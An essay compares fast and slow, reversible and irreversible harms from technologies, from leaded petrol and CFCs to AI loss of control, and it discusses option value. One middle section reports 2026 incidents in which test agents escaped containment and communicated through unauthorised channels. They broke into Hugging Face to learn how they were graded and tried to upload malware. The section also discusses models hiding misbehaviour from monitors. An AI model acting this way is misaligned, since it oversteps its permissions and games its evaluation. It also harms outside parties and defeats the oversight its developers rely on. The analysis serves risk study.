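Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a slower route in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), in which no AI has to deceive or attack anybody. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, and companies need workers and customers, which gives ordinary people some power over these institutions even where they have no vote. If AI systems did most of the work and generated most public revenue, institutions would have less reason to look after people. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with states that live on oil revenue, which often answer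 less to their citizens than states that live on taxes.

Each step can make sense to whoever takes it. A company that keeps slow and expensive human managers loses business to one that doesn't, and a government that limits its own use of AI may fall behind its rivals. The changes also reinforce one another, because companies that have grown rich on AI can lobby for laws that suit them. The result would resemble Bostrom's whimper, except that ordinary firms and ministries would take the place of enhanced beings.

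Sienicki and Sienicki divide the loss of human control to AI into three stages. People hand important decisions to AI systems, then lose meaningful influence over what happens, and finally lose every realistic way of getting it back. Only the last stage makes the harm irreversible. Airline passengers hand over all control to the pilot for a few hours, but they can choose another airline next time. Sienicki and Sienicki add that a permanently disempowered humanity might still be alive and prosperous, in which case people might not realise that they had lost anything.

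The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh makes a related distinction between *decisive* and *accumulative* existential risk from AI. Decisive risk means an open takeover, such as one by an uncontrollable superintelligence. Accumulative risk means that smaller harms, such as cyberattacks, manipulation and the erosion of economic and political institutions, weaken society until it collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed. Accumulative risk differs from gradual disempowerment because human attackers do much of the damage and the end can be abrupt. It is closer to the sudden collapse of tropical ozone in Newman's simulation.

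Millions of unemployed voters would probably protest long before anyone took away their votes, while the law was still on their side. But by the time people had a good reason to change course, hospitals and tax offices might no longer be able to work without the AI systems, so this may be another case of Collingridge's dilemma of control. No one knows how fast people's influence would fade. The case for gradual disempowerment is mostly an argument about incentives, and very few measurements support it.

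Current safety tests would give little warning of a gradual loss of control. Chin, who treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks, reports that AI companies typically test their models for skills relevant to weapons, cyberattacks and sudden loss of control. Chin's list does not include tests for gradual loss of control, which would be hard to add because the harm lies in how thousands of institutions change, and examining one model cannot reveal that.

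### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, argued in April 2025 that people should think of AI much as they think of electricity or the internet. Their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, separates inventing AI methods from turning them into products, and both from the slow process in which people and organisations change their habits to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor think most benefits and harms come from using AI, so they expect large effects to take decades even if the methods improve very fast.

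Their main historical example is the electric motor. For nearly forty years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity, because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and reorganise the work before they could benefit from it. Learning is also slower when mistakes are dangerous. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, taught itself chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but this took more than two decades because a mistake on the road can kill someone.

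They expect errors to come to light while the stakes are still low. Suppose somebody asks a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owner would switch it off and its maker would redesign it long before anyone put one in charge of anything important. Regulators can learn in the same way. After automated trading apparently contributed to a stock market crash in 2010, they introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too far.

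A deceptive system might pass such tests on purpose. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay acknowledges that leading models already show some deception, but treats it as an engineering problem. Developers can examine a model's internals and use other AI systems to monitor it. They can also limit its access, which works whether or not the model is aligned.

The best argument for the normal-technology view is that being capable of something is different from having the power to do it. An AI system gets most of its power from people who connect it to bank accounts, factories or weapons, and each time someone has a chance to refuse.

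Narayanan and Kapoor admit several exceptions. They leave out military AI. They also concede that a company might be so big that its failure "might take down civilization with it", and that very rapid adoption could leave regulators no time to intervene. They also cite social media, where researchers still disagree about how much harm recommendation algorithms have done. Leaded petrol stayed in use so long for a similar reason, which suggests that some harms from AI could be hard to correct even if AI is an entirely normal technology.

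### Who adopts AI first

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group known for *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over most AI research and then improves extremely fast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* (2025), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, begins by claiming that they had been watching the wrong users. Hospitals are slow to approve AI tools, but the reply cites a study in which 76 per cent of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without asking their hospitals. Another survey found that the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19 to 79 per cent in a year.

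These figures count everyone who uses AI, however little, and light use may not change much. Narayanan and Kapoor cited a finding that 40 per cent of American adults used generative AI in August 2024, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of all working hours. People can also use AI without giving it control of anything important, as when a doctor asks a chatbot about a drug.

The AI Futures Project has a better argument about AI companies, governments and armed forces, which it considers the most important adopters. An AI company can use a new model in its own research the day training ends. If models speed up the research that produces better models, slow adoption by hospitals and factories hardly matters. The group expects this loop to start within two to ten years. It compares the curve of progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep but continuous, so its argument does not depend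 on a sudden jump.

The AI Futures Project thinks that safeguards outside the model are useful for early systems, partly because they give people more time, but that much more capable systems would get round them. Similarly, good passwords and spam filters stop ordinary criminals but not a determined intelligence service, so spy agencies also worry about whether their own staff are loyal.

The two sides also disagree about how to treat uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment a *speculative* risk, because the true risk might be zero and further research could show that it is. They compare it with an asteroid that astronomers gave a 2 per cent chance of hitting the Earth, until more measurements resolved the uncertainty. The AI Futures Project replies that in early March 2020 many people dismissed a global pandemic as speculative because nobody had yet shown that the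 new coronavirus would spread elsewhere as it had in Wuhan. It wants governments to prepare for a world in which "we get exactly one chance to handle the biggest risk of all".

Narayanan and Kapoor answered in September 2025 in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, published in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology. They felt that the reply "mostly talks past us" and declined to go through it point by point. They argued that an AI system can't remove many of the limits on its power by improving its own design, because it needs permission, money, equipment and data from the real world. Rapid self-improvement would therefore not produce superintelligence by itself, in their view. They also said that if they were wrong, they would more likely be wrong about everything than slightly wrong.

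This is a reasonable answer about the economy, since even a brilliant drug designer has to wait for clinical trials. It is weaker as an answer about control, because requiring permission doesn't limit a system that can act without it.

### What both sides accept

In November 2025, Narayanan and Kapoor published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology* in Asterisk with three of the people behind *AI 2027*. The essay defines "strong AGI" (artificial general intelligence) as AI that can learn, adapt and work independently at least as well as the best people, and do nearly everything they can do faster and more cheaply. Both sides broadly agreed that AI is a normal technology until strong AGI exists. They also agreed that it would not be one if somebody built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade.

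The *AI 2027* forecasters considered it more likely than not that strong AGI would arrive within a decade, with median dates of 2030, 2033 and 2035. Narayanan and Kapoor think strong AGI cannot be built in a laboratory alone, because it would have to learn from the real world, which takes time. They said that if it did arrive within a decade, their view would have failed or stopped being useful.

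All five agreed that developers had not solved alignment and that people should treat every AI system as possibly misaligned. None of them would let current systems run data centres or nuclear weapons on their own, and all of them thought that rapid, secret AI progress could be catastrophic. So their disagreement about whether people can learn from mistakes is mainly about systems much stronger than current ones.

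### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, was testing how well several of its models could hack. It had reduced their safeguards and was supposed to have cut them off from the internet. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the models got out, compromised part of OpenAI's research network and then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI attributed most of the activity to an unreleased internal research model.

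Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) report in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* that hundreds of agents took part and that they broke in to find out how the test was being graded. The agents had also communicated with one another through channels OpenAI had not authorised.

The damage was limited. *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* (Dubach, 2026) reports that Hugging Face recovered a record of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents reached five customer datasets, some internal passwords and keys, a database and some stored code. Hugging Face found no sign that it had shipped tampered software to users, although that doesn't prove the agents were unable to tamper with it.

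Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments. Anthropic, a rival, also had loss-of-control incidents in 2026.

More cases at OpenAI became public in early September. Kapoor and Narayanan mention agents that used an old wiki to communicate despite restrictions, and others that attacked a software repository to try to upload malware.

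### Repairs and calls to slow down

OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published in late August, found that the safeguards in the company's public products would have identified the agents' activity as unsafe. The company planned to tighten security on its research network, test it regularly, monitor the reasoning that models write as they work, put more effort into alignment and centralise its response to incidents.

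Others wanted the whole industry to slow down. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on it to "pace the frontier". Kapoor and Narayanan interpret this as a concern that safety work is not keeping up with what the models can do.

### Trial and error, so far

This looks like a case in which trial and error worked. People noticed the harm and traced it to OpenAI's agents within weeks. Everyone who needed to act was alive and able to, and the damage was small enough to repair. About six weeks after the break-in, OpenAI published an account of what had gone wrong and a plan to fix it. The makers of leaded petrol never offered the public such a plan, although a plan does not by itself fix the problem.

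The events also fit much of what Narayanan and Kapoor had predicted. The misbehaviour came to light in a test, and OpenAI set about tightening its controls. OpenAI's finding about its public safeguards supports their claim that controls outside a model can catch it if it is misaligned, though OpenAI was assessing its own products. The Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, which disclaims special expertise in AI, treats the break-in as a case of new risks looking much like old ones. It sees little evidence that the agents acted of their own volition. That may be true, but it hardly affects the danger. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that a system can cause a catastrophe without being conscious or hostile.

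One part of the OpenAI incident counts against the normal-technology view. Narayanan and Kapoor had assumed that organisations would give access gradually, as a system proved reliable, but these agents took access that nobody had given them. The containment failed, so a small trial that was supposed to provide a warning harmed outsiders, which did not happen in Rowe and Martin's experiments on mice.

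The incidents say much less about whether people could correct a far stronger system. Both sides had expected people to be able to stop the systems of 2026. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that future systems will be able to prevent correction and that they won't, and would have given a 99 per cent chance in either case that a break-in by this year's agents would do only limited damage. After learning that it did, the odds are:

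(0.5 × 0.99) ÷ (0.5 × 0.99) = 1

Yudkowsky and Soares have not changed their view. They are worried about a system that could stop its developer from switching it off, and nothing suggests that these agents could have stopped OpenAI. A long record of successful shutdowns would therefore be reassuring about systems of roughly the same strength, but it would provide little evidence about the first system that could resist.

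Repairs to models could also make the record of incidents misleading. A model trained not to misbehave in ways its developers can see may stop misbehaving, or may continue in ways they can't see. According to Kapoor and Narayanan, many AI safety researchers expect alignment to get harder as agents learn to reason covertly. Kapoor and Narayanan themselves seek a middle ground between those researchers and computer security specialists. If models' ability to hide misbehavior improved faster than developers' ability to detect it, the number of reported incidents would fall as the danger rose.

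Correction could fail even without a sudden leap in ability. Sienicki and Sienicki write the gap between what AI systems can do and what people can control as:

G(t) = C_AI(t) − C_control(t)

C_AI stands for the capabilities of AI systems at time t, and C_control for people's combined ability to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Every repaired fault raises C_control, but the gap still widens if C_AI rises faster. Sienicki and Sienicki admit that there is no agreed way to measure either quantity. They add that a widening gap may still leave a safe margin and that a constant one may already be dangerous. Still, the signs that OpenAI missed before the break-in suggest that its monitoring had fallen behind its models.

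### Telling the three views apart

Some of the most debated AI news, such as a record test score or an embarrassing blunder, is weak evidence for either view. In the joint essay, both sides thought that AI systems might match or beat human experts on most existing tests by 2027 or 2028, and neither would be very surprised if AI still couldn't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029.

| View | Observations that would favour it |
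|---|---|
| Sudden and final | AI research speeds up sharply once AI does most of it; models behave differently when they can tell that someone is testing them; safeguards that held weaker models fail on stronger ones |
| Gradual and final | Institutions can no longer work without AI; people keep their votes and legal rights but can't get decisions reversed; governments depend less on taxes from people's work and serve them worse |
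| Normal technology | Organisations still take decades to hand over important tasks; systems that misbehave lose access; lessons from one generation of models work on the next |

Narayanan and Kapoor think their whole thesis is more likely to be wrong if AI systems achieve self-improvement. A commenter in the online discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer* reports that Narayanan would also revise his view considerably if a fairly general personal assistant worked out of the box in 2025 or 2026. That test is rather vague, since people can disagree about how often such an assistant could fail and still count as working. In the Persuasion interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), he still expected the main effects to take decades.

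On self-improvement, Narayanan and Kapoor's *At a glance* lists an August 2026 article that found AI agents could not yet do open-ended AI research. The article used two case studies, too few to show how quickly the agents are improving. To measure that, researchers would have to repeat the same kind of test on each new generation of models.

Only the disaster itself would prove that a sudden and final loss of control can happen, so people have to rely on weaker evidence. Perhaps the most useful evidence would come from taking a safeguard that worked on one model and testing it, unchanged, on a stronger model inside much better containment. Repeated failures would show that developers were starting again with each generation of models, though they would not prove that a future system could escape all correction.

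Gradual disempowerment is easier to test, because people can try taking decisions back from AI systems. A hospital or a tax office could switch off its systems for a week, with some warning, and see whether the staff can still do the work. If they can't, people who still remember how to do it can retrain them.

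## Whether the cases fall into two kinds

People who study AI disagree about whether its harms would come quickly or slowly, and the older cases are also hard to sort. Italicized entries in the table describe what people fear or project, and the others describe what has already happened.

| Harm | Latency | Reach | Can people undo it? | Warnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal smoke | Days to years | Towns and their surroundings | The dirty air, within weeks; the deaths, never | Visible from the start |
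| Carbon dioxide | About 10 years for each release | Global | *Not for 1,000 years or more, without removals* | Theory, 1896; official report, 1979 |
| Leaded petrol | Years | Mostly near roads | Not for the children exposed | Theory, 1922; factory deaths, 1924 |
| CFCs | Decades | Global | *Yes, by the 2060s or 2070s* | Theory, 1974; ozone hole, 1985 |
| A bomb igniting the air | *Almost none* | *Global* | *Never* | Theory, 1942 |
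| A collider accident | *None, or unknown* | *The Earth or beyond* | *Never* | Theory, 1999 |
| Smoke from a nuclear war | *Months to years* | *Global* | *The cold, in about 10 years; the deaths, never* | Theory, 1982 |
| Escaped recombinant bacteria | *Unknown* | *Possibly global* | *Possibly never* | Theory, early 1970s; reassuring tests by 1979 |
| Escaped mirror bacteria | *Unknown* | *Possibly global* | *Possibly never* | Theory, 1992 and 2024 |
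| AI, sudden loss of control | *Short* | *Global* | *Never* | Theory; break-ins, 2026 |
| AI, gradual loss of control | *Years or decades* | *Global* | *Never* | Theory; few measurements |
| AI as a normal technology | *Varies* | *Varies* | *Mostly* | Early mistakes |

Old technologies are usually said to cause slow, correctable harms, and new ones sudden, permanent harms. Of the four harms that have already happened, only the damage from CFCs was both slow and largely correctable. Coal smoke killed people within days, while carbon dioxide and leaded petrol did slow but lasting damage.

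Every harm in the table that would be fast, worldwide and irreversible is in italics. Physicists have all but ruled out two of them, and experiments made the fears about recombinant bacteria look exaggerated, but nobody has ruled out the others. The contrast is therefore partly between a historical record and forecasts, which tend to be simpler than events. The ozone hole, for instance, opened at a height and in a season that nobody had predicted. The feared harms might also turn out to be harder to classify than they now seem.

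### Beyond experience and insurance

The philosopher Hans Jonas made a claim close to Bostrom's nearly thirty years earlier, in *Technology and Responsibility* (Jonas, 1973). He begins with a chorus from Sophocles' *Antigone*, in which people plough the earth year after year without wearing it out. Jonas thinks older ethics could deal mainly with neighbours and contemporaries, because the effects of an act stayed close to it in space and time. The effects of modern technology accumulate and spread around the world and far into the future. Each generation acts in conditions that earlier ones have changed, where "the lessons of experience are powerless".

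Jonas's argument applies even when harm builds up gradually, so it suits carbon dioxide better than the atomic bomb. He concludes that people have a duty to find out what their technology will do. Because people can do more than they can predict, he adds, they also have a duty to admit what they don't know.

Jonas overstates the case against learning from experience. Governments learned from a cumulative, worldwide harm when they tightened the Montreal Protocol. Permanent damage is also much older than modern technology. Polynesian settlers reached New Zealand in about 1300 and hunted the moa, giant flightless birds, to extinction within about two centuries. Jonas could reply that losing the moa is nothing like losing the biosphere, but the difference is one of scale.

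The sociologist Ulrich Beck distinguishes modern global risks from earlier industrial ones by whether they can be insured. Industrial societies tolerated accidents partly because somebody could pay for the damage. Beck (2006), in *Living in the world risk society*, argues that this no longer works for global risks, because nobody can confine them to one place, calculate their consequences or compensate for them. Money can't restore a climate that has changed irreversibly, so Beck, following François Ewald, thinks precaution has to replace compensation.

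*From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?* lists the three historical periods in Beck's scheme as pre-industrial, industrial and "risk" societies. Leaded petrol fits them badly because it went on sale in 1923, but its harm was slow and hard to trace, features that Beck associates with the newest risks.

The main objection is that insurers cover more than Beck supposed. Ericson and Doyle (2004), in *Catastrophe risk, insurance and terrorism*, report findings that challenge many of his claims about catastrophes and insurability. But they also found the insurance system fragile and thought that insurers' decisions could leave some people without cover. Bougen (2003), in *Catastrophe risk*, examines new ways of financing catastrophes. He attributes these partly to worries that catastrophes were uninsurable and partly to capitalist ingenuity. Investors in a catastrophe bond, for example, earn high interest but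 lose their money if a particular disaster happens.

These schemes work because a hurricane or a terrorist attack leaves most of the world economy intact to pay the claims. After a nuclear war that ruined harvests everywhere, an insurance policy would be worthless. Beck seems right that some harms are uninsurable, but those harms are more extreme than he thought, and insurance becomes harder to provide long before it becomes impossible.

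### More than two classes

In *Prometheus Unbound*, Klinke and Renn (1999) judge risks by eight criteria, including how far the damage spreads, how long it lasts, whether it is reversible and how long it takes to appear. Even if each criterion were a yes-or-no question, there would be 256 combinations. Many of these rarely occur, so Klinke and Renn use six classes, named after Greek myths.

A *Sword of Damocles* is a disaster that could happen at any moment but probably won't, such as the failure of a dam or a nuclear power station. *Cassandra*, named for the prophetess whom nobody believed, covers harms that are severe and likely but remote enough for people to ignore. *Pandora's box* covers harms that spread widely and persist, such as those from long-lived organic pollutants. Nuclear weapons belong to *Cyclops*, named for the one-eyed giant, because people can estimate the damage but not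 the probability.

Cassandra is probably the most useful of these for comparing old and new technologies. Klinke and Renn argue that a long delay creates a false impression of safety, and that people use the hope of a future remedy as an excuse for doing nothing. This describes the response to carbon dioxide quite well.

One technology can fall into several classes, though. The scheme's summary table puts the greenhouse effect under Pythia, the class for risks whose size and probability are both uncertain, and human-caused climate change under Cassandra. This is because sudden changes, such as an ice sheet becoming unstable, fall under Pythia, while gradual warming falls under Cassandra. Carbon dioxide would also suit Pandora's box, since its effects are global and persistent. The scheme therefore classifies harms better than it classifies technologies.

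Renn later returned to dividing risks into two kinds. *Things are different today* (Renn, Lucas and colleagues, 2017) contrasts conventional risks, which rich countries have managed well, with *systemic* risks, which they have not. Fatal accidents at work, a conventional risk, fell in Germany from almost 5,000 in 1960 to fewer than 500 in 2014. Systemic risks are global and tightly interconnected. Small changes can push them past tipping points, and which of several futures follows depends partly on chance.

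Their main example is the financial crisis of 2008. It spread quickly around the world, but governments survived it and revised the banking rules. Financial crises also recur, so policymakers get repeated chances to learn from them. Renn and colleagues cite research suggesting that policymakers usually forget the lessons within a few decades, which is a serious failing but different from having no chance to learn.

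Bostrom takes another approach. His vulnerable world hypothesis holds that if technology keeps developing, the devastation of civilisation will at some point become extremely likely unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, governments can't reliably stop every individual, no authority can reliably make governments cooperate, and a few people would destroy civilisation if they could. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 per cent of the world's people, or a fall in world output of more than half lasting over a decade. He sorts the possible vulnerabilities by who would do the damage and why.

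| Bostrom's type | Who does the damage | His scenario | Nearest case |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, "easy nukes" | Individuals or small groups | Anyone can make a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery | Mirror bacteria, if they became easy to make |
| 2a, "safe first strike" | A few powerful states | The side that attacks first escapes almost unharmed | Nuclear arsenals |
| 2b, "worse global warming" | Huge numbers of people, each doing slight harm | Greenhouse gases warm the planet by 15 or 20°C | Carbon dioxide |
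| 0, "surprising strangelets" | Nobody on purpose | A physics experiment destroys the Earth by accident | Colliders |

In one version of the "worse global warming" scenario, greenhouse gases build up for a long time with little visible effect, and then the temperature rises sharply. A slow, cumulative process can therefore devastate civilisation if enough people have a reason to contribute to it. A gradual loss of control to AI would have the same structure.

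The hypothesis is hard to test, because a world that has avoided devastation so far may have been safe or lucky. Bostrom says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true. His image of an urn is misleading if it suggests that each invention has a fixed colour, because a later invention can make an earlier one safe. He allows for this by saying that a vulnerability opens when a dangerous technology appears and closes when adequate protection does. A technology's danger therefore depends partly on whether the protection arrives in time, so technologies don't divide simply into black balls and white ones.

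### Warning time and response time

Trial and error stops working if people can't respond before the damage becomes irreversible. A simple ratio expresses this:

time from a usable warning to the point of no return ÷ time needed to respond

People can still prevent the harm by starting at once if the ratio of the time left to intervene to the time needed to react is above one, but not if it is below one. Lenton, Rockström and colleagues use the inverse ratio in *Climate tipping points*, and say that "we have lost control" when it exceeds one. They argue that for some tipping points the time left may already be close to zero, while reaching net zero emissions would take at least 30 years.

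CSIRO's carbon budgets show how the ratio works for warming. The years available are again based on emissions falling in a straight line from their 2026 level to zero.

| Warming limit | Years available | Years needed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 7 | 30 | 0.2 |
| 1.7°C | 24 | 30 | 0.8 |
| 2°C | 48 | 30 | 1.6 |

The ratio rises steadily with the limit, but somewhere between 1.7 and 2°C the outcome changes from failure to success. All three rows concern the same gas in the same year, so the difference can't depend on the technology alone.

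The ratio for a single limit also changes over time. Fossil emissions since the Charney report of 1979, plus what remains for 1.5°C, come to at least 1,450 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. If emissions had fallen in a straight line to zero, even from the 2026 rate of 43.3 billion tonnes a year, they would have taken 67 years to reach this total (2 × 1,450 ÷ 43.3). With a response time of 30 years, the ratio in 1979 was at least 2.2. But clean energy was so expensive then that the response might well have taken longer than 67 years.

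For CFCs, the theoretical warning came in 1974, and in the simulation of a world without the treaty, tropical ozone began to collapse in about 2053. The world needed 36 years to phase the gases out almost completely:

79 ÷ 36 ≈ 2.2

The true figure is lower, because the gases stay in the air for decades after production stops. If the industry had used bromine, there might have been no usable warning.

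Governments can raise the ratio of time available to time needed by responding faster. During the Cuban missile crisis, a message between Washington and Moscow could take 12 hours, while a long-range missile needed only about half an hour, a ratio of 0.04. The hotline raised the ratio by speeding up messages. For mirror bacteria, the 2024 warning came perhaps 10 to 30 years before anyone could make them. If a binding ban took 13 years, as long as the CFC treaty took from the first warning to the signing, the ratio would be between 0.8 and 2.3.

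A ratio above one does not always mean that trial and error would work, since the warning may have come from theory. To test whether it would work, the time available has to be measured from when damage or a small trial first reveals the harm. For CFCs that was 1985, which still left decades. If a bomb had ignited the air, there would have been no time. People who waited for damage from stratospheric soot, an established mirror bacterium or an uncontrollable superintelligence would also be too late, however quickly they acted.

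The best evidence for a difference in kind is that, if the fears are correct, trial and error would fail completely for these harms. A usable warning would have to come from theory or from a safe substitute, such as the mice in the polyoma experiments.

The difference still doesn't separate new technologies from old ones. For each child who breathed leaded fumes, there was a point after which the harm could not be undone. The 1996 American ban on leaded petrol came in time for children born after it, but 71 years too late for those growing up beside roads in 1925.

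Missing the deadline also matters much more for some harms than for others. An extra year of carbon dioxide emissions adds about 0.02°C of warming, whereas containing a fast-growing organism a week late could be as bad as containing it a century late. Even when people can no longer stop a process, they may be able to slow it. Lenton and colleagues report that ice sheets past their tipping points could take ten thousand years to melt at 1.5°C of warming, but less than a thousand above 2°C. Slower melting would give coastal cities far longer to move.

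Nobody knows these times exactly, so the sharp line becomes blurred for planners. Suppose a response could take anywhere from 5 to 15 years, with every length equally likely. A warning 10 years ahead gives a 50 per cent chance of responding in time, and each further year adds 10 percentage points until success is certain at 15 years. The chance rises gradually even though the response itself will either arrive in time or not.

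### Cases in between

Some harms fall between the two extremes. A harm can be fast or slow, local or global, and reversible or irreversible, and examples of most of the eight combinations are easy to find. The 2008 financial crisis was fast, global and mostly reversible. The gas leak at Bhopal was fast, local and irreversible for its victims. Sewage slowly killed most of the fish in the Thames in London, but they came back after the city improved its treatment works.

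Even nuclear wars include intermediate cases. In the six wars that Xia and colleagues modelled, the bombs and the famine together would kill or leave without food about 4, 15, 23, 33, 40 and 85 per cent of the world's people. The war with 250 bombs of 15 kilotons falls just short of Bostrom's 15 per cent threshold for devastation, and the one with 250 bombs of 50 kilotons crosses it. It would be strange to say that these two wars differ in kind just because the larger bombs push the total past that threshold.

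Some processes have few intermediate outcomes, which gives some support to dividing disasters into two kinds. A fusion reaction in the air either dies out or keeps going, and an escaped organism either multiplies faster than it dies or disappears. But even an organism that spreads may stop at a coastline, as rabbits did in Australia.

### Whether losing the future is different

The moral argument for a difference in kind is that extinction would prevent all future generations from existing, as well as killing everyone alive. On Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ future lives, this makes extinction more than a million times worse than killing the same number of people without ending humanity.

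Jonas reaches a similar conclusion without adding up lives. He thinks that people have a duty to preserve the species, which goes beyond prudence for those now alive. According to Young's *Hans Jonas*, he bases this duty on nature's "volition" towards the evolution of conscious life, and concludes that people must never put the existence of human life at stake. Most biologists would deny that evolution aims at anything. Without that premise, the duty needs another foundation, though people may still find the duty itself convincing.

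One reply is that disasters short of extinction can also cost humanity its future. Suppose a war leaves survivors, but there is a 1 in 100 chance that they later die out because of it. The expected loss of future lives is:

0.01 × 10¹⁶ = 10¹⁴

If a war carried a 1 in 100 chance that survivors would never recover, the expected loss on Bostrom's accounting would be a hundredth of the loss from immediate extinction. If such a war were also a hundred times as likely as immediate extinction, the two risks would be equally serious. The 1 in 100 figure is invented, and nobody knows how well survivors would recover. But anyone who treats smaller catastrophes as unimportant is assuming that the chance of never recovering is tiny.

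People who give no weight to lives that have not begun have even less reason to treat extinction as a separate category, because in their view killing everyone would be less than a fifth worse than the largest war that Xia and colleagues modelled.

Bostrom set the threshold of his vulnerable world hypothesis well below extinction. He argued that even people who strongly distrust government surveillance would presumably accept much more of it if it were necessary to prevent the occasional destruction of whole regions. Renn and colleagues leave the threshold to each person's values. They allow for *lexicographic* preferences, under which a person first compares options by whether they could lead to a catastrophe, and considers other advantages and disadvantages only if the options are equal in that respect. One person might count only extinction as such a catastrophe, while another might also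 count a famine that killed a billion people.

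## How to decide when an error cannot be undone

Even someone whose first priority is avoiding a catastrophe has to decide whether to use a technology that is probably safe. Refusing it means giving up a benefit, and using it risks an irreversible loss. In the 1970s, economists worked out how much postponing such a decision can be worth.

### What waiting is worth

*Option value* is the gain from keeping a choice open until more is known. Environmental economists call it quasi-option value because they use the shorter name for something else. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* gives the example of a forest that could be cleared for farming. Nobody can get the old forest back once it is cleared, but an owner who leaves it standing can still clear it later, when biologists may know more about what lives there. The idea goes back to Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and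 Irreversibility* (1974) and to work that the French economist Claude Henry published in the same year.

Suppose a new technology would bring in £10 billion in its first year. After that, it would be worth another £50 billion if it is safe, which has a probability of 0.9, or do £200 billion of damage if it is not. Nobody could withdraw it. In billions of pounds, the expected value of deploying it now is:

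10 + (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 200) = 35

Now suppose that researchers could find out within a year whether the technology is safe. A society that waited would lose the first £10 billion, but it would deploy the technology only if the answer was good:

0.9 × 50 = 45

Waiting is better, even though the technology is probably safe and deploying it now would be worthwhile on average. Waiting is no longer better if people can withdraw the technology before it does damage, or if they learn nothing by waiting.

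| Situation | Deploy now | Wait a year |
|---|---|---|
| No way back, and waiting reveals the truth | 35 | 45 |
| People can withdraw it in time, and waiting reveals the truth | 55 | 45 |
| No way back, and waiting teaches nothing | 35 | 25 |

The £50 billion doesn't affect the choice in the top row, because society gets it either way if the technology is safe. Waiting costs £10 billion and avoids an expected loss of £20 billion. With these figures, waiting is better whenever the chance of harm is above 5 per cent (10 ÷ 200). Waiting would still be better in the top row with imperfect research, as long as the research detected an unsafe technology more than half the time and never raised a false alarm.

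Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, explain the concept as a correction for a common mistake. A planner who forgot that research was under way would compare the value of deploying the technology now (35) with the value of waiting without new information (25), and would deploy at once. Waiting with the information is worth 45, so the information is worth 20. An imaginary tax of 20 on immediate deployment would reduce its value to 15, and the planner would wait. Fisher and Hanemann add that planners who allow for future learning from the start do not need this correction.

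An irreversible act can still be the right choice. If the chance of harm were 2 per cent, the expected loss would be only £4 billion, and waiting would cost more than it saved. Option value can also matter less in practice than ordinary errors of valuation. The OECD cites a study of forests in Costa Rica which found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that properly valuing the forests' benefits to the rest of the world mattered considerably more.

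### When waiting teaches nothing

People learn from waiting only if someone uses the time to do research. The American government neglected the research on leaded petrol that its own committee had requested in 1926. Sales continued, so the country was deploying the technology without that research rather than waiting.

The same confusion affects arguments about the climate. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, contrasts "wait and learn" with "act, then learn". A forest owner keeps a choice open by doing nothing, but a government that does nothing about carbon dioxide lets lasting warming build up. Cutting emissions keeps the choice open, because people could burn the fuel later if the danger turned out to be small.

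With some technologies, people get the information by using them. An oil company, for example, has to drill exploratory wells to find out how much oil there is. The economist Myrick Freeman raised this as an objection to the theory in 1984, and Fisher and Hanemann accepted that it strengthens the case for at least some development. But they thought that uncertainty about environmental damage was usually different, because scientists could study it separately from the development. For example, biologists can find out whether a forest's plants are useful as medicines without clearing the forest.

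A small trial can sometimes provide the information at much lower risk. Suppose that deploying a tenth of the technology brings a tenth of the first year's benefit, does a tenth of the damage if it is unsafe, and reveals the truth within the year:

1 + (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 20) = 44

This is nearly as good as waiting for perfect research, and much better than deploying everything at once. But the calculation assumes that a small trial can do only a small amount of harm. If the technology is an organism that multiplies by itself, a tenth of the release could do all the damage:

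1 + (0.9 × 50) − (0.1 × 200) = 26

The trial is now worse than full deployment, because it carries the full risk but provides only a tenth of the early benefit. Learning from small trials works only when the possible harm is proportional to the size of the trial, as it was with Rowe and Martin's mice.

### A speed limit that depends on the evidence

People learn about most technologies both by using them and by waiting. *Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both in one mathematical model. *Learning by doing* means finding out about a technology's harms by scaling it up. *Learning by waiting* means keeping the scale the same while time passes and research continues. Scaling up is risky in this model because nobody can scale back down, but waiting delays the benefits.

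A firm chooses how far to scale the technology at each date, and a regulator can tax the firm or forbid it to scale further. The technology is either good or bad, and the larger the scale, the more society gains from a good one or loses from a bad one. The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, but it is more willing to take risks because it escapes some of the harm or captures an outsized share of the gains. In the worked example, a firm that had to pay for only a quarter of the damage would expect 50 from deploying now (10 + 45 − 5) and 45 from waiting for the research, so it would deploy now even though society would do better to wait.

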